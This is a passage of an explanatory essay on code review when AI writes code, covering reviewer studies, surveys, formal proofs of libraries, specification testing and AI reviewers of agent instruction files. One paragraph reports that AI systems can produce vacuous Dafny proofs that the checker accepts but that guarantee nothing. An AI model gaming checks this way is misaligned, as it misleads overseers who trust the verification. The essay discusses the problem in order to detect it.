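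No test of the program's present output could reveal this fault, because the output is correct. Once the maintainer has stated the rule, though, a simple program could find most violations from the text of the code. The benchmark therefore supports the view that much of a reviewer's judgement can be written down, but that doing so takes a lot of work. Producing the criteria for one task took 40 hours of an expert's time, and some of those criteria are in ordinary English, which an AI model then has to interpret.

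### What reviewers miss

A project's history does not always show that anyone judged a change. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that about 14% of merged human-written changes in the public GitHub projects they examined had received no human review. When a reviewer approves a change without comment, the history does not record what the reviewer considered.

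Sometimes the missing step was simply to time the program before and after a change, which a machine would have done more reliably than a reader. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements for 30 merged changes in which AI agents tried to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code. That isn't a mistake, since a faster program should still give the same results, but such tests provide no evidence about speed.

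Reviewers also approve code that triggers static analyser warnings. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers AI-written refactoring, which is meant to tidy code without changing what it does. Projects merged 73.5% of these changes. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings, often while removing old ones, and some introduced security warnings that nobody visibly discussed. The record does not show whether the reviewers knew the warnings were false alarms, as in the engine sensor case, or never looked at them.

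Experiments with planted mistakes avoid this problem because the researchers know which mistakes are there. In 2021 Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them with several years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly, a well-known security fault. Many found the fault only after the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability, and 60 did not find it even then. In a later experiment, the same group found that telling reviewers to look for security problems greatly improved detection, but adding a checklist did not significantly improve it further.

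The people who needed the warning evidently knew enough to recognise the fault, but they had not been looking for it. A checker with a rule about unchecked input applies it to every line of every change, whereas a reviewer will think of only some of the relevant things she knows about a system while she reads.

Complicated code makes this worse. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions, some of which were wrong. The developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex.

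Size has a similar effect. In 2006 the review-tool company SmartBear published a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found fewer defects per line in large changes than in small ones. The company recommended that people review no more than about 400 lines at a time. Large changes may contain fewer defects per line, for instance because much of the code is repetitive, so the figures don't prove that the reviewers were tired. But they fit what reviewers say about themselves. One told Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues that he trusts the automated tests when a change is really big. If that is common, human judgement contributes least to the largest changes.

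### Reviewing code written by AI

AI agents can produce large changes quickly, and at first many projects merged them with little scrutiny. In the GitHub data of Agarwal and colleagues, more than half of the merged agent-written changes in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. However, for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if these developers count as independent reviewers, but less if they count as authors checking their own work.

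Agarwal and colleagues could not settle such questions from the numbers, so they turned to what practitioners say. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review and used AI models to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100, almost all from people who work with code. From these claims they built a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Its central idea is that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises its reviews. This agrees with what the Microsoft programmers said about familiarity. But the sources are opinions, some from companies that sell tools and some from people who want to abolish human review, and the researchers offer the theory for others to test.

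Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions twice, once about changes written by people and once about changes written mainly by AI. The table shows some of their answers.

| What respondents said they do | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
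| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The respondents use tests more when reviewing AI-written code but are less willing to treat them as a reason to approve it. This is reasonable if the same AI model wrote the code and the tests, since the same misinterpretation of the task may affect both. The drop in requests for clarification is harder to interpret, because one version of the question mentioned the author and the other mentioned the person who had prompted the AI.

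*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, shows the same caution about changes that have passed their automated checks. For refactoring, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI-written change without further explanation than a human-written one, and 21 were more willing. The difference was smaller for added tests, where 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. Passing a check establishes the same thing whoever wrote the code, but the reviewer's guess about what the check doesn't cover depends on the author. With a colleague, she can base that guess on years of earlier work.

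People may be less strict in practice than they report. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, developers were about equally willing to accept a revision whether it was labeled as written by a person or by AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey, because the experiment changed only the label, while the survey respondents were thinking of whole situations in which the code was unfamiliar and nobody was accountable for it. But the survey can't show that reviewers catch more mistakes in AI-written code.

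In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), Latif, Raihan and colleagues asked 116 developers in Bangladesh how carefully they read AI-generated code. A quarter said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and the rest skimmed it or ran it straight away. Nearly all the developers had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53). Careful reading was much more common among developers with at least eight years of experience, about half of whom read every line.

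These developers were checking code they had requested themselves, so they knew what it was for, which a colleague reviewing it might not. Both answers also came from the same questionnaire, and people who like to think of themselves as careful may claim to read closely and make few mistakes. But developers who hardly look at their code will miss some of its bugs, which could make the real connection stronger than the reported one. The survey can't separate these effects.

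### When there is no author to ask

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 158 respondents explained why they found AI-written changes harder to approve. The most common reason, which 64 gave, was that the code might not fit the project's architecture, business rules or unwritten constraints. Forty-seven mentioned unclear intent. One wrote that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to", and that they therefore had to work out on their own anything that looked wrong.

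The refund routine shows what the reviewer loses when she can't ask the author about the code. If a colleague wrote it, she can ask him why it pays everything back to the card. He may reply that customers complained about expired vouchers, a problem she didn't know about and that the firm will want to deal with in some other way. Or he may realise that he forgot about vouchers, in which case she knows to look closely at the rest of his change.

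If an AI model wrote the routine, she can ask the person who requested it, but that person may have asked for "refunds" and never thought about vouchers. She can also ask the model, as some of the survey respondents do. It may well give a sensible reason, but unless it had access to the shop's instructions or records, that reason is only a guess about what the shop wants, and she has to check it herself.

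An author also remains responsible for the code afterwards. The share of respondents who would stop a review because nobody clearly owned the change was 14.6% for human-written code and 29.3% for AI-written code. In Naur's terms, these respondents worried about merging a program whose theory nobody had. A project can avoid this if the person who submits the code studies it until they can explain and change it, but this uses some of the time the AI saved.

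When a reviewer explains an objection to the author, she normally puts some of her contextual knowledge into writing. This seems to happen less with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by the time they took, and writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written code than for human-written code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines changes that maintainers had marked as worthless AI output, most of which they had closed without comment. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines the discussions of fixes by AI agents that developers had rejected. Where the researchers could identify a reason, it most often concerned the relevance of the fix, but they found no clear reason for the rejection of 151 fixes.

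Maintainers with dozens of useless submissions understandably don't explain each rejection at length. But every unexplained rejection leaves the next contributor, human or AI, with no more context than the last one had.

### Whether checkers and people struggle with the same code

If people and checkers had trouble with entirely different code, each could cover for the other. To test whether their difficulties overlap, Feldman and colleagues combined six earlier experiments in which people had tried to understand a total of 211 short pieces of Java. They ran four verification tools on the same code and counted the false alarms. Code that produced more false alarms tended to be slightly harder for people to understand. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, describe this as a small correlation of 0.23. A correlation of this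 size accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

One of their examples suggests why the connection exists. A program can check that a position in a list exists before reading from it, or it can read first and catch the error if the position doesn't exist. Both versions do the same thing, but the second is more roundabout, so people have to think harder about it and many tools give a false alarm. A program may also omit the check because another part of the code has already made it. The tool then warns because nobody has stated this fact, and a human reader has to look for it.

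De Silva and colleagues tested whether the warnings could help predict which code people would find difficult. They trained six types of machine-learning model on features such as code length and the reader's experience, then trained them again with the number of warnings included. The predictions did not improve significantly. This is consistent with the earlier correlation, because long and convoluted code tends to produce warnings, and the models' inputs already included measures of length and structure.

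Both studies have the same limitation as evidence about context. The participants read short extracts from programs they had not worked on. In the larger of the two collections used for the predictions, each extract had 5 to 13 lines. The researchers measured how hard the code was to follow, which does not depend on knowing a firm or its customers. The faulty refund routine could be short, clear and free of warnings, and readers who understood every line could still miss the card rule.

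## Writing and checking specifications when proofs are cheap

A proof would not have caught the violation of the card rule either, unless somebody had first stated the rule. For decades this hardly mattered to most teams, because proofs took too much work for them to attempt. The seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its proof has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

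AI systems now write proofs much faster. Kleppmann considers this one of the best uses for them, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the system has to try again, so its mistakes do no harm. But the checker does not detect a specification that fails to describe what the program should do.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use, for example to read images or unpack files.

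The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing. A fuzz test passes a huge number of partly random inputs to one entry point of a library and reports any that make the program crash, but it gives no information about inputs it didn't try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers took the outcome that each test expects and extended it to all inputs up to a certain size:

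for every input *x* under 64 MB, the program exits normally on *x*.

A program exits normally if it doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion (a check its programmers wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

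Anthropic did not have to decide what any of these libraries should do, because the fuzz test writers had already picked the entry points, programmers had already written the assertions, and the rest of the property is the same for every library. The conversion from test to specification was automatic, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

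The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs that use a fixed amount of memory and run on a RISC-V processor, and it relies on a formal description of how Linux behaves. Most laptops and servers have other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Later the same month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program for x86 processors from start to finish. These processors are much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to describe formally.

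Comparing the 239 proofs with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates how much less work proofs now take, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 developers specified what the kernel should do and proved that it does it. The 239 proofs only show that certain programs don't fail in certain ways. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion. The lower figure fits better with OpenNET's count of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. People won't read proofs this long, and they don't need to if the checker is trustworthy.

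### Where a checker can replace the reviewer

A checker can replace the reviewer for faults such as a library writing outside its own memory. The rule against this is the same for a music player and a hospital database, so a person can state it, and a checker can apply it, without any information about what the software is for. The checker also covers every input, whereas many of the reviewers in Braz's experiment overlooked a missing input check until the researchers warned them.

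The project also shows how much fuzz testing had missed. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML.

A reviewer still needs to check these fixes because the property is weak. A library that returned immediately without reading its input would never crash. Suppose a program that reads a list of payments crashes when one entry is malformed. One fix rejects the whole list with an error message, and another skips the bad entry and processes the rest. The checker would accept either fix, since both remove the crash. To choose between them, the reviewer needs to know what happens to the payments afterwards.

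The faulty refund routine doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. A fuzz test that sent the routine a million orders would report nothing unless somebody had added an assertion about cards.

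Some properties that depend on what a program is for are already written down. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compressed data format, conforms to RFC 1950, its published standard. Engineers had agreed on the standard in 1996, so nobody had to ask what the code was supposed to do, but somebody still had to check that the formal version of the standard meant the same as the English one.

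### When an AI system also writes the specification

Most software has no published standard, and developers have started to let AI systems write the formal description as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic. With a couple of short prompts, he had Claude Opus 5.5 formally describe one of the company's software packages, mostly in Lean. This led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs.

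Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real, but they point out that such an exercise doesn't answer the question "is this code correct?" They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but their distinction between finding bugs and showing that code is correct is sound. A developer can check a suspected bug by running the program, so a mistake in the formal description that led to it wastes only a little time. If the description leads to a successful proof instead, nothing prompts anybody to look for a mistake in it.

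They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, much as Dodds predicted. Keles, who is optimistic about the technology, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems with this label can still have bugs.

### What "remove duplicates" means

Lahiri proposes that AI systems should turn a user's informal request into a specification that a machine can check, and calls this intent formalization. It can be as simple as a few tests or as demanding as a full specification with a proof. His request to remove duplicates, which could turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, shows what this involves. AI models typically write a program that gives the first result. For a user who wanted the second, Lahiri gives a postcondition, which is a condition that must hold when the program finishes. It amounts to two checks:

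```
for x in result:
    assert original.count(x) == 1

for x in original:
    if original.count(x) == 1:
        assert x in result
```

The first check requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. This rules out the result 1, 2, 3, 4, because 2 occurs twice in the original. The second check requires every number that occurs exactly once in the original to appear in the result. Without it, an empty result would pass.

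To find out whether a specification like this is any good, Lahiri tests it with examples, much as a programmer tests code. He uses two measures:

- The specification should accept every example that pairs an input with a correct output.
- It should reject the example after somebody has altered the output. The score is the share of altered outputs that it rejects.

Neither measure requires a program, so people can test a specification before the code exists. The table shows both measures applied to the postcondition above, with altered outputs chosen for illustration.

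| Output for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 | Does the user want it? | Does the postcondition accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | No |
| 1, 3 | No | No |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | No | Yes |
| 4, 3, 1 | Only if the order doesn't matter | Yes |

The postcondition accepts 1, 1, 3, 4. A program for removing duplicates could therefore meet this specification and still return a duplicate, because both checks count how often a number occurs in the original list and neither counts how often it occurs in the result. One more line would fix this:

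```
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

The output in the last row, 4, 3, 1, is incorrect only if the user wants the numbers in their original order, in which case the specification needs another condition. If the order doesn't matter, the output is correct, and rejecting it would be a mistake. The original postcondition rejects two of the four incorrect outputs if order matters and two of three if it doesn't, so its score also depends on what the user wants.

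Much also depends on who chooses the alterations. Lahiri writes that they should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make. A specification can easily reject a list of random numbers and still accept a small, plausible error.

### A specification that experts rated strong

People can overlook such gaps even when they are looking for them. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. It has two conditions. No element may occur twice in the result, and for every *x*,

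*x* is in the result ⇒ *x* is in *a* and *x* is in *b*.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Take the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose common elements are 2 and 3. The specification correctly rejects 2, 3, 5, because 5 is in neither condition's reach: it does not occur in both lists. It also rejects 2, 3, 3. But it accepts 2 on its own, and it accepts an empty list, since an empty list contains nothing that could break either condition. The arrow must point both ways:

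*x* is in the result ⇔ *x* is in *a* and *x* is in *b*.

Now the result has to contain every common element, and the specification rejects all four wrong answers.

Lahiri found the fault by altering outputs automatically. This was harder than with the Python example because a computer cannot simply run a formula that begins "for every *x*", so he had to develop a way to evaluate such formulas symbolically. In the whole collection, the method found five errors that the human labellers had missed: three specifications that experts had labelled wrongly and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

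The experts knew what common elements are, which may be why they missed the gap. A reader who knows what the specification ought to require can easily supply the missing half without noticing. Context helps a reviewer see that a rule is missing, but it can also make an incomplete rule look complete. A mechanical test doesn't fill in missing requirements, so it is better for checking a formula of this kind.

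*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) addresses cruder failures by separating three questions about AI-written proofs. The first is whether the checker accepts the proof, which the paper treats as the weakest test. The second is whether the proof is about the specification at all. In Dafny, an AI system can prove a program "correct" without guaranteeing anything about its result, so the paper proposes a simple filter that requires at least one of the program's guarantees to mention a definition from the separate specification. The third is whether that definition captures what people asked for. A definition that is true of everything passes the filter, but Lahiri's altered outputs would expose it because it would reject none of them.

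### Asking the user

Altered outputs cannot show whether the order of a list matters. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues first described in 2022, relies on the user to answer such questions. An AI model writes several programs for the same request, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which the programs' outputs differ. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

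When a user requested a program to find the shared elements of two lists, one question was whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user said no, meaning that the result should contain each element only once. The user didn't have to read code or write a formula. The approved examples could also serve as tests for later versions of the program.

In a 2024 study, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. With TiCoder, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it, and they found the work less demanding. This is a large effect, but the tasks were small, self-contained functions from benchmarks, and the researchers must have known what each function was supposed to do in order to score the answers. The study therefore shows that well-chosen examples help people apply a decision that somebody has already made, but not how well they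 help people who have yet to decide what they want.

Another experiment from 2024 did not involve the user. AI models wrote postconditions from English descriptions of functions, and the researchers tested them on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught only one bug in eight, but these included some that Daikon had missed. Daikon is an older tool that monitors a program as it runs and records the conditions that always hold. If a program always makes the same mistake, Daikon will record the mistake as normal behaviour, whereas an English description may show what should have happened.

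The AI models in both experiments are now several generations old, and researchers have since moved on to larger pieces of software. Lahiri describes three systems:

- ClassInvGen (2025) writes conditions that must hold for a whole data structure in C++. One good condition can replace hundreds about single functions, which leaves people with much less to review.
- 3DGen (2025) starts from the English text of internet standards and has produced verified programs for reading 20 network formats.
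- VeriStruct (2026) proved nearly all the functions in 11 modules of Rust code.

This progress is mainly in writing specifications and proofs. Lahiri writes that how people and AI systems should work together on specifications is largely unexplored.

### Specifications in working projects

Professionals who prove software correct knew that requirements mattered before AI made proofs cheap. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analyses interviews with 29 of them. Ten brought up the balance of costs and benefits, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Cheaper proofs largely address that complaint. But 11 said that verification is only feasible, or only useful, when the requirements are well defined, and cheaper proofs don't change that.

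Twelve interviewees described finding bugs in the code or its specification as a success, which made the attempt worthwhile for them even apart from the final guarantee. Most of the interviewees were researchers, and more than half helped develop verification tools, so they probably didn't exaggerate the limits of their own methods.

*KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that wrote proofs for the part of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel, that manages memory. The system searches the project for relevant definitions and earlier proofs, writes a proof, and corrects it until the checker accepts it. It solved 51% of test problems that involved several files, compared with 4.5% for an AI model that was only given repeated attempts. Knowledge of the project matters for proofs too, but here that knowledge was already in the project's files, where a program could find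 it.

The system proved 23 kernel functions that nobody had verified before, and the kernel's developers reviewed and accepted the proofs. Some of the specifications were wrong, and people had to repair them. Liu and colleagues rely on the checker to establish that a proof is valid, but engineers decide whether it goes into the project.

No checker can compare a specification in ordinary English with the code. Firms often need such documents when they replace an old system whose rules exist only in its code. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, have one AI model write questions and answers from the code, and another answer the same questions from the document alone. If the answers differ, an AI model revises the document. In one example, the code gives a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000, but the document gives 20%.

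They tried this on 15 programs from a demonstration credit-card system. At first, the answers agreed for 59% of 911 questions that the AI model revising the document never saw. After seven revisions, they agreed for 89%. Progress slowed down because each revision also spoiled some passages that had been right. Let *F* be the share of questions on which the answers agree, *a* the share of disagreements that a revision repairs, and *b* the share of agreements that it spoils. After the revision, the share is

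(1 − *b*)*F* + *a*(1 − *F*).

Gains and losses cancel out when *F* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the first revision of 13 of the programs, *a* was 0.634 and *b* was 0.052, so the balance point was about 92%. In the seventh revision of all 15 programs, 21 answers improved and 21 got worse.

An expert then checked samples of the work against the code. The AI-written reference answers correctly described what the code does in 119 of 120 cases. But 27 of 120 verdicts on the original documents were wrong, and five of 30 edits had introduced false claims. A panel of five specialists looked at 24 supposed faults in the documents, confirmed 15, rejected seven and split evenly on two. They disagreed mostly about screens and navigation, where the right verdict depends on what the firm wants the new system to preserve.

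The method also treats the code as correct. Suppose the firm had always promised its customers 20% off orders of 1,000 or more. Then the document was right, and the code had been overcharging them. The method would still flag the document, and the suggested correction would make the bug an official requirement. Erata and colleagues say that firms have to record intended changes separately, but that only helps if somebody knows about the promise.

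### What remains for the user

Lahiri's view that only the user can judge a specification seems to lead to a regress, in which each new tool moves the problem without solving it. A checker compares the code with the specification, and another program compares the specification with examples, but somebody still has to say whether the examples are right.

Concrete examples make the user's task easier. Experts misjudged a two-line formula about common elements, but almost anyone can say whether the common elements of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 could be an empty list. Knuth similarly used examples to improve his formula for line breaks. The user may also have few questions to answer. If an AI model's programs represent eight different readings of a request, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can be enough to single one out. A program can detect without the user's help that a specification contradicts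 itself or accepts everything.

Each example covers only one case, though, so the program that remains after the questions may still be wrong on other inputs. A formula covers every case but is harder to judge. Using both helps because the examples can reveal mistakes in the formula, and a proof can then show that the program satisfies the corrected formula on all inputs.

The user can't settle every question about what a program should do. The person who asked for the program may get to decide whether the order of a list matters, but the card processor decides whether a shop may refund 70 to a card that it charged 40. A shop assistant who approved that refund as an example would be sincerely mistaken, and every tool that relied on the answer would enforce the mistake. For questions like this, the tool needs an answer from the right person or document.

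The refund routine also shows how a tool can raise a matter that the user has not thought of. In that example, the customer paid 60 by voucher and 40 by card, and then returned goods worth 70. Several AI-written routines might divide the refund differently:

| Rule | To the card | To the voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the card | 70 | 0 |
| The card first, up to what it paid | 40 | 30 |
| In proportion to the payment | 28 | 42 |

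TiCoder's method would find this disagreement and turn it into a question for the user. An employee who had forgotten the card rule might well remember it on seeing the first row, and one who had never heard of it would at least learn that there was something to find out. But if all the routines sent everything to the card, their results would match and the question would not come up. That could easily happen if one AI model wrote them all.

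Altering the outputs doesn't depend on such disagreement. The shop's first specification limits only the total refund, so it accepts every way of dividing the 70 between card and voucher. A tool that moved money from one to the other would find that the specification still accepted the result, and could prompt a person to say whether the division matters. Nobody would need to know the card rule beforehand, because the order record already lists the two payments separately.

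Both methods can only vary what the description already contains. A tool could have generated questions for the designers of the Thule radar about every combination of position, distance and speed, but none would have mentioned the moon, because the designers' simplified model of the sky left it out. If a question had described an object at the moon's apparent distance, the designers would have confirmed that the system should report it. An AI system trained on text about radar might have mentioned the moon anyway, but only by using knowledge from outside the specification, as a human reviewer does.

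## AI reviewers that read informal context

An AI reviewer, meaning an AI model that judges whether a project should accept a change, can work without a specification. It can read ordinary prose, including the description of the change, the discussion that led to it and any documents the firm provides. The argument against checkers relies on the difficulty of translating what people know into a formal language. An AI reviewer doesn't need that translation, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to it.

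If a comment next to the refund routine mentioned the firm's agreement with its card processor, a language model could use that comment to flag when the routine refunds more to a card than the agreement allows. The model might also work out how this limit applies to phone payments and gift cards, although nobody has written a formula for either.

In return, the firm gives up the guarantee that a proof provides. An AI reviewer offers only an opinion, and like a person, it may overlook or misread the comment. Only testing can show how far to trust such opinions, and the tests so far have given very different results.

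### Where the context is

An AI reviewer can use only the context it can access. The agreement with the card processor may be in a folder it can search. The agreement may instead be in the legal department's files, which it can't open. The rule is then on record, but the AI reviewer is no better off than a checker. Or the firm may have lost the agreement years ago, and only one human reviewer still knows the rule, from an angry phone call.

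The firm can open the legal files by changing a permission. If the agreement is lost, somebody has to ask the reviewer about it, or she has to think to mention it. She then only has to write a sentence, which is much less work than writing a formula, but the firm still depends on her remembering at the right moment.

AI models have also learned a great deal from public text. They may have learned that card companies commonly restrict refunds this way, but they can't have learned what a small shop promised its customers by letter. Similarly, a system trained on text about radar might have flagged the moon.

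Human reviewers in very large organisations also depend on records. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes codebases so big that neither the AI agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. She writes that reviewers of such codebases have the evidence they need only if the surrounding system has recorded it.

In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. One explanation was that the AI models lacked unwritten knowledge of the repository, which some developers remarked on. This included what data the code would have to handle and why an odd-looking line had to stay to support older versions.

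METR started a follow-up later that year. Developers who took part in both studies needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no effect. METR considered the figure unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the study. The slowdown is therefore a finding about the past, but the remarks about unwritten knowledge don't depend on it.

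### Reviewing instructions for AI agents

Programmers on many projects now write down this kind of knowledge for coding agents, in files with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The files list conventions to follow, commands to run and parts of the project to leave alone. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studies how people and AI reviewers judge changes to these files. The files are a good test of informal judgement because no compiler or test suite can determine whether an instruction is true, necessary or up to date.

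The researchers collected 2,870 changes from 2,246 popular GitHub projects. In about a third of the changes, the authors or their tools had declared the use of AI. In 69% of the changes, the new instructions were part of a larger change, usually to code, and reviewers often commented only on the rest. Only 792 of the 2,870 changes received a comment that evaluated the instructions. The share is probably lower outside this sample, since the researchers included only changes with at least one comment from someone other than the author.

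They then sorted the comments without knowing who had written them. About 74% of the human comments and 57% of the AI comments contained an evaluation. Most of the other human comments were bare approvals, and nearly all the other AI comments only summarized the change.

The evaluations fell into 16 categories. Human reviewers most often objected that something was missing, such as a command or a prerequisite. Each of these objections was a way of getting something a person knew written into a file. AI reviewers most often commented on spelling and layout. They also noticed conflicts with other files, such as instructions that named a different version of a tool from the one in the project's settings.

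Several categories came almost entirely from people. In one project, a reviewer pointed out that the instructions mentioned a "public" directory that didn't exist, and guessed that the author had taken it from the project's security advice. In another, a reviewer noted that a problem described in the instructions no longer occurred because the project had since adopted a new tool. A reviewer at Quarkus, a framework for Java programs, asked whether the project really wanted AI agents to use a certain feature.

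These comments show what reviewers chose to mention, but an AI reviewer may have been able to say more if asked, so Yang and colleagues tested this directly. They checked the human comments against the code, the web and the author's later actions, and discarded 25 that were wrong. They could restore the project to its state at the time of the review for 446 changes, about which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns.

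Codex with the AI model GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then each reviewed every change once. Each had the whole project before and after the change, along with the change's title and description. Two people compared the results with the human concerns. They counted a concern as recovered only if they could quote a passage in which the AI reviewer raised it in the same direction, though the suggested remedy could differ.

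OpenCode recovered 75 of the 1,912 concerns (3.9%), Claude Code 62 (3.2%) and Codex 25 (1.3%). Together they recovered 132, or 6.9%. The table shows nine of the 16 categories, giving each one's share of all comments in the original reviews and then its test results.

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments | Human concerns in the test | Recovered by OpenCode, Claude Code, Codex |
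|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% | 648 | 27, 22, 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% | 199 | 8, 10, 6 |
| The content is too trivial to include | 5.6% | 0.4% | 146 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A command or link won't work | 5.1% | 8.2% | 134 | 6, 9, 9 |
| The text conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% | 111 | 8, 2, 0 |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% | 98 | 5, 5, 1 |
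| Spelling or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% | 76 | 2, 0, 0 |
| The content is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% | 69 | 5, 4, 4 |
| It refers to something that never existed | 1.5% | 0.3% | 38 | 0, 0, 0 |

The missed concerns mattered to the authors. Where the outcome is known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one product found. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers treated an author's action as a sign that a concern was valid, but this affects both groups alike.

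### Whether the blindness is structural

Yang and colleagues call the AI reviewers "structurally blind" to concerns that need human judgement. They argue that a lack of context can't explain the misses, because the AI reviewers had the full repository, and that these reviewers do worst where no external standard exists. Their results only partly fit this account.

In real projects, AI reviewers comment on spelling and layout more than on anything else. In the test, however, the three products recovered at most two of the 76 human concerns about these. OpenCode and Claude Code each did better on concerns about whether a rule should exist at all, which ought to be among the hardest questions. The numbers are small, but these AI models can recognise a spelling mistake, so inability is unlikely to explain the low recovery.

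The test measures how often two reviewers pick the same remark out of many possible ones. An instruction file can leave out dozens of things, and two sensible people may name different ones. The products received no credit for valid concerns that no human had raised. The study doesn't report how many of the same concerns a second human reviewer would have raised, which we would need to know to interpret a score of 3.9%. Members of the same project would probably score above 4%, since they share a lot of context, but they would be nowhere near 100%.

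The products also had less context than the human reviewers, who could use the web, old discussions and their own memories. The researchers sensibly turned off web access and trimmed the project's history so that the AI reviewers could not look up how the original review had ended. Yang and colleagues recommend that future AI reviewers search earlier discussions and commit messages, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem.

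One of their examples of an invented fact seems to result from the study's set-up. A human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the current version with long-term support. Codex and Claude Code both said that Java 25 was the latest such version and told the author to update. Java 25 did come out with long-term support in September 2025, so the AI reviewers had apparently judged an old change by facts that became true later.

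Other misses cannot be explained this way. None of the products recovered any of the 38 concerns about references to things that never existed. In one of these cases, the instructions for a Microsoft software library referred to a directory that the project did not have, and OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly. A reviewer or a very simple program could have found this mistake by listing the project's directories, so the failure had nothing to do with tacit knowledge.

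In a different case, from an Nvidia project, the author had decided to focus on one version of Python and leave out graphics processors for now, and Codex recommended the opposite on both points. Unless the title or description mentioned these decisions, Codex and any human reviewer from outside the project could only guess what the author wanted.

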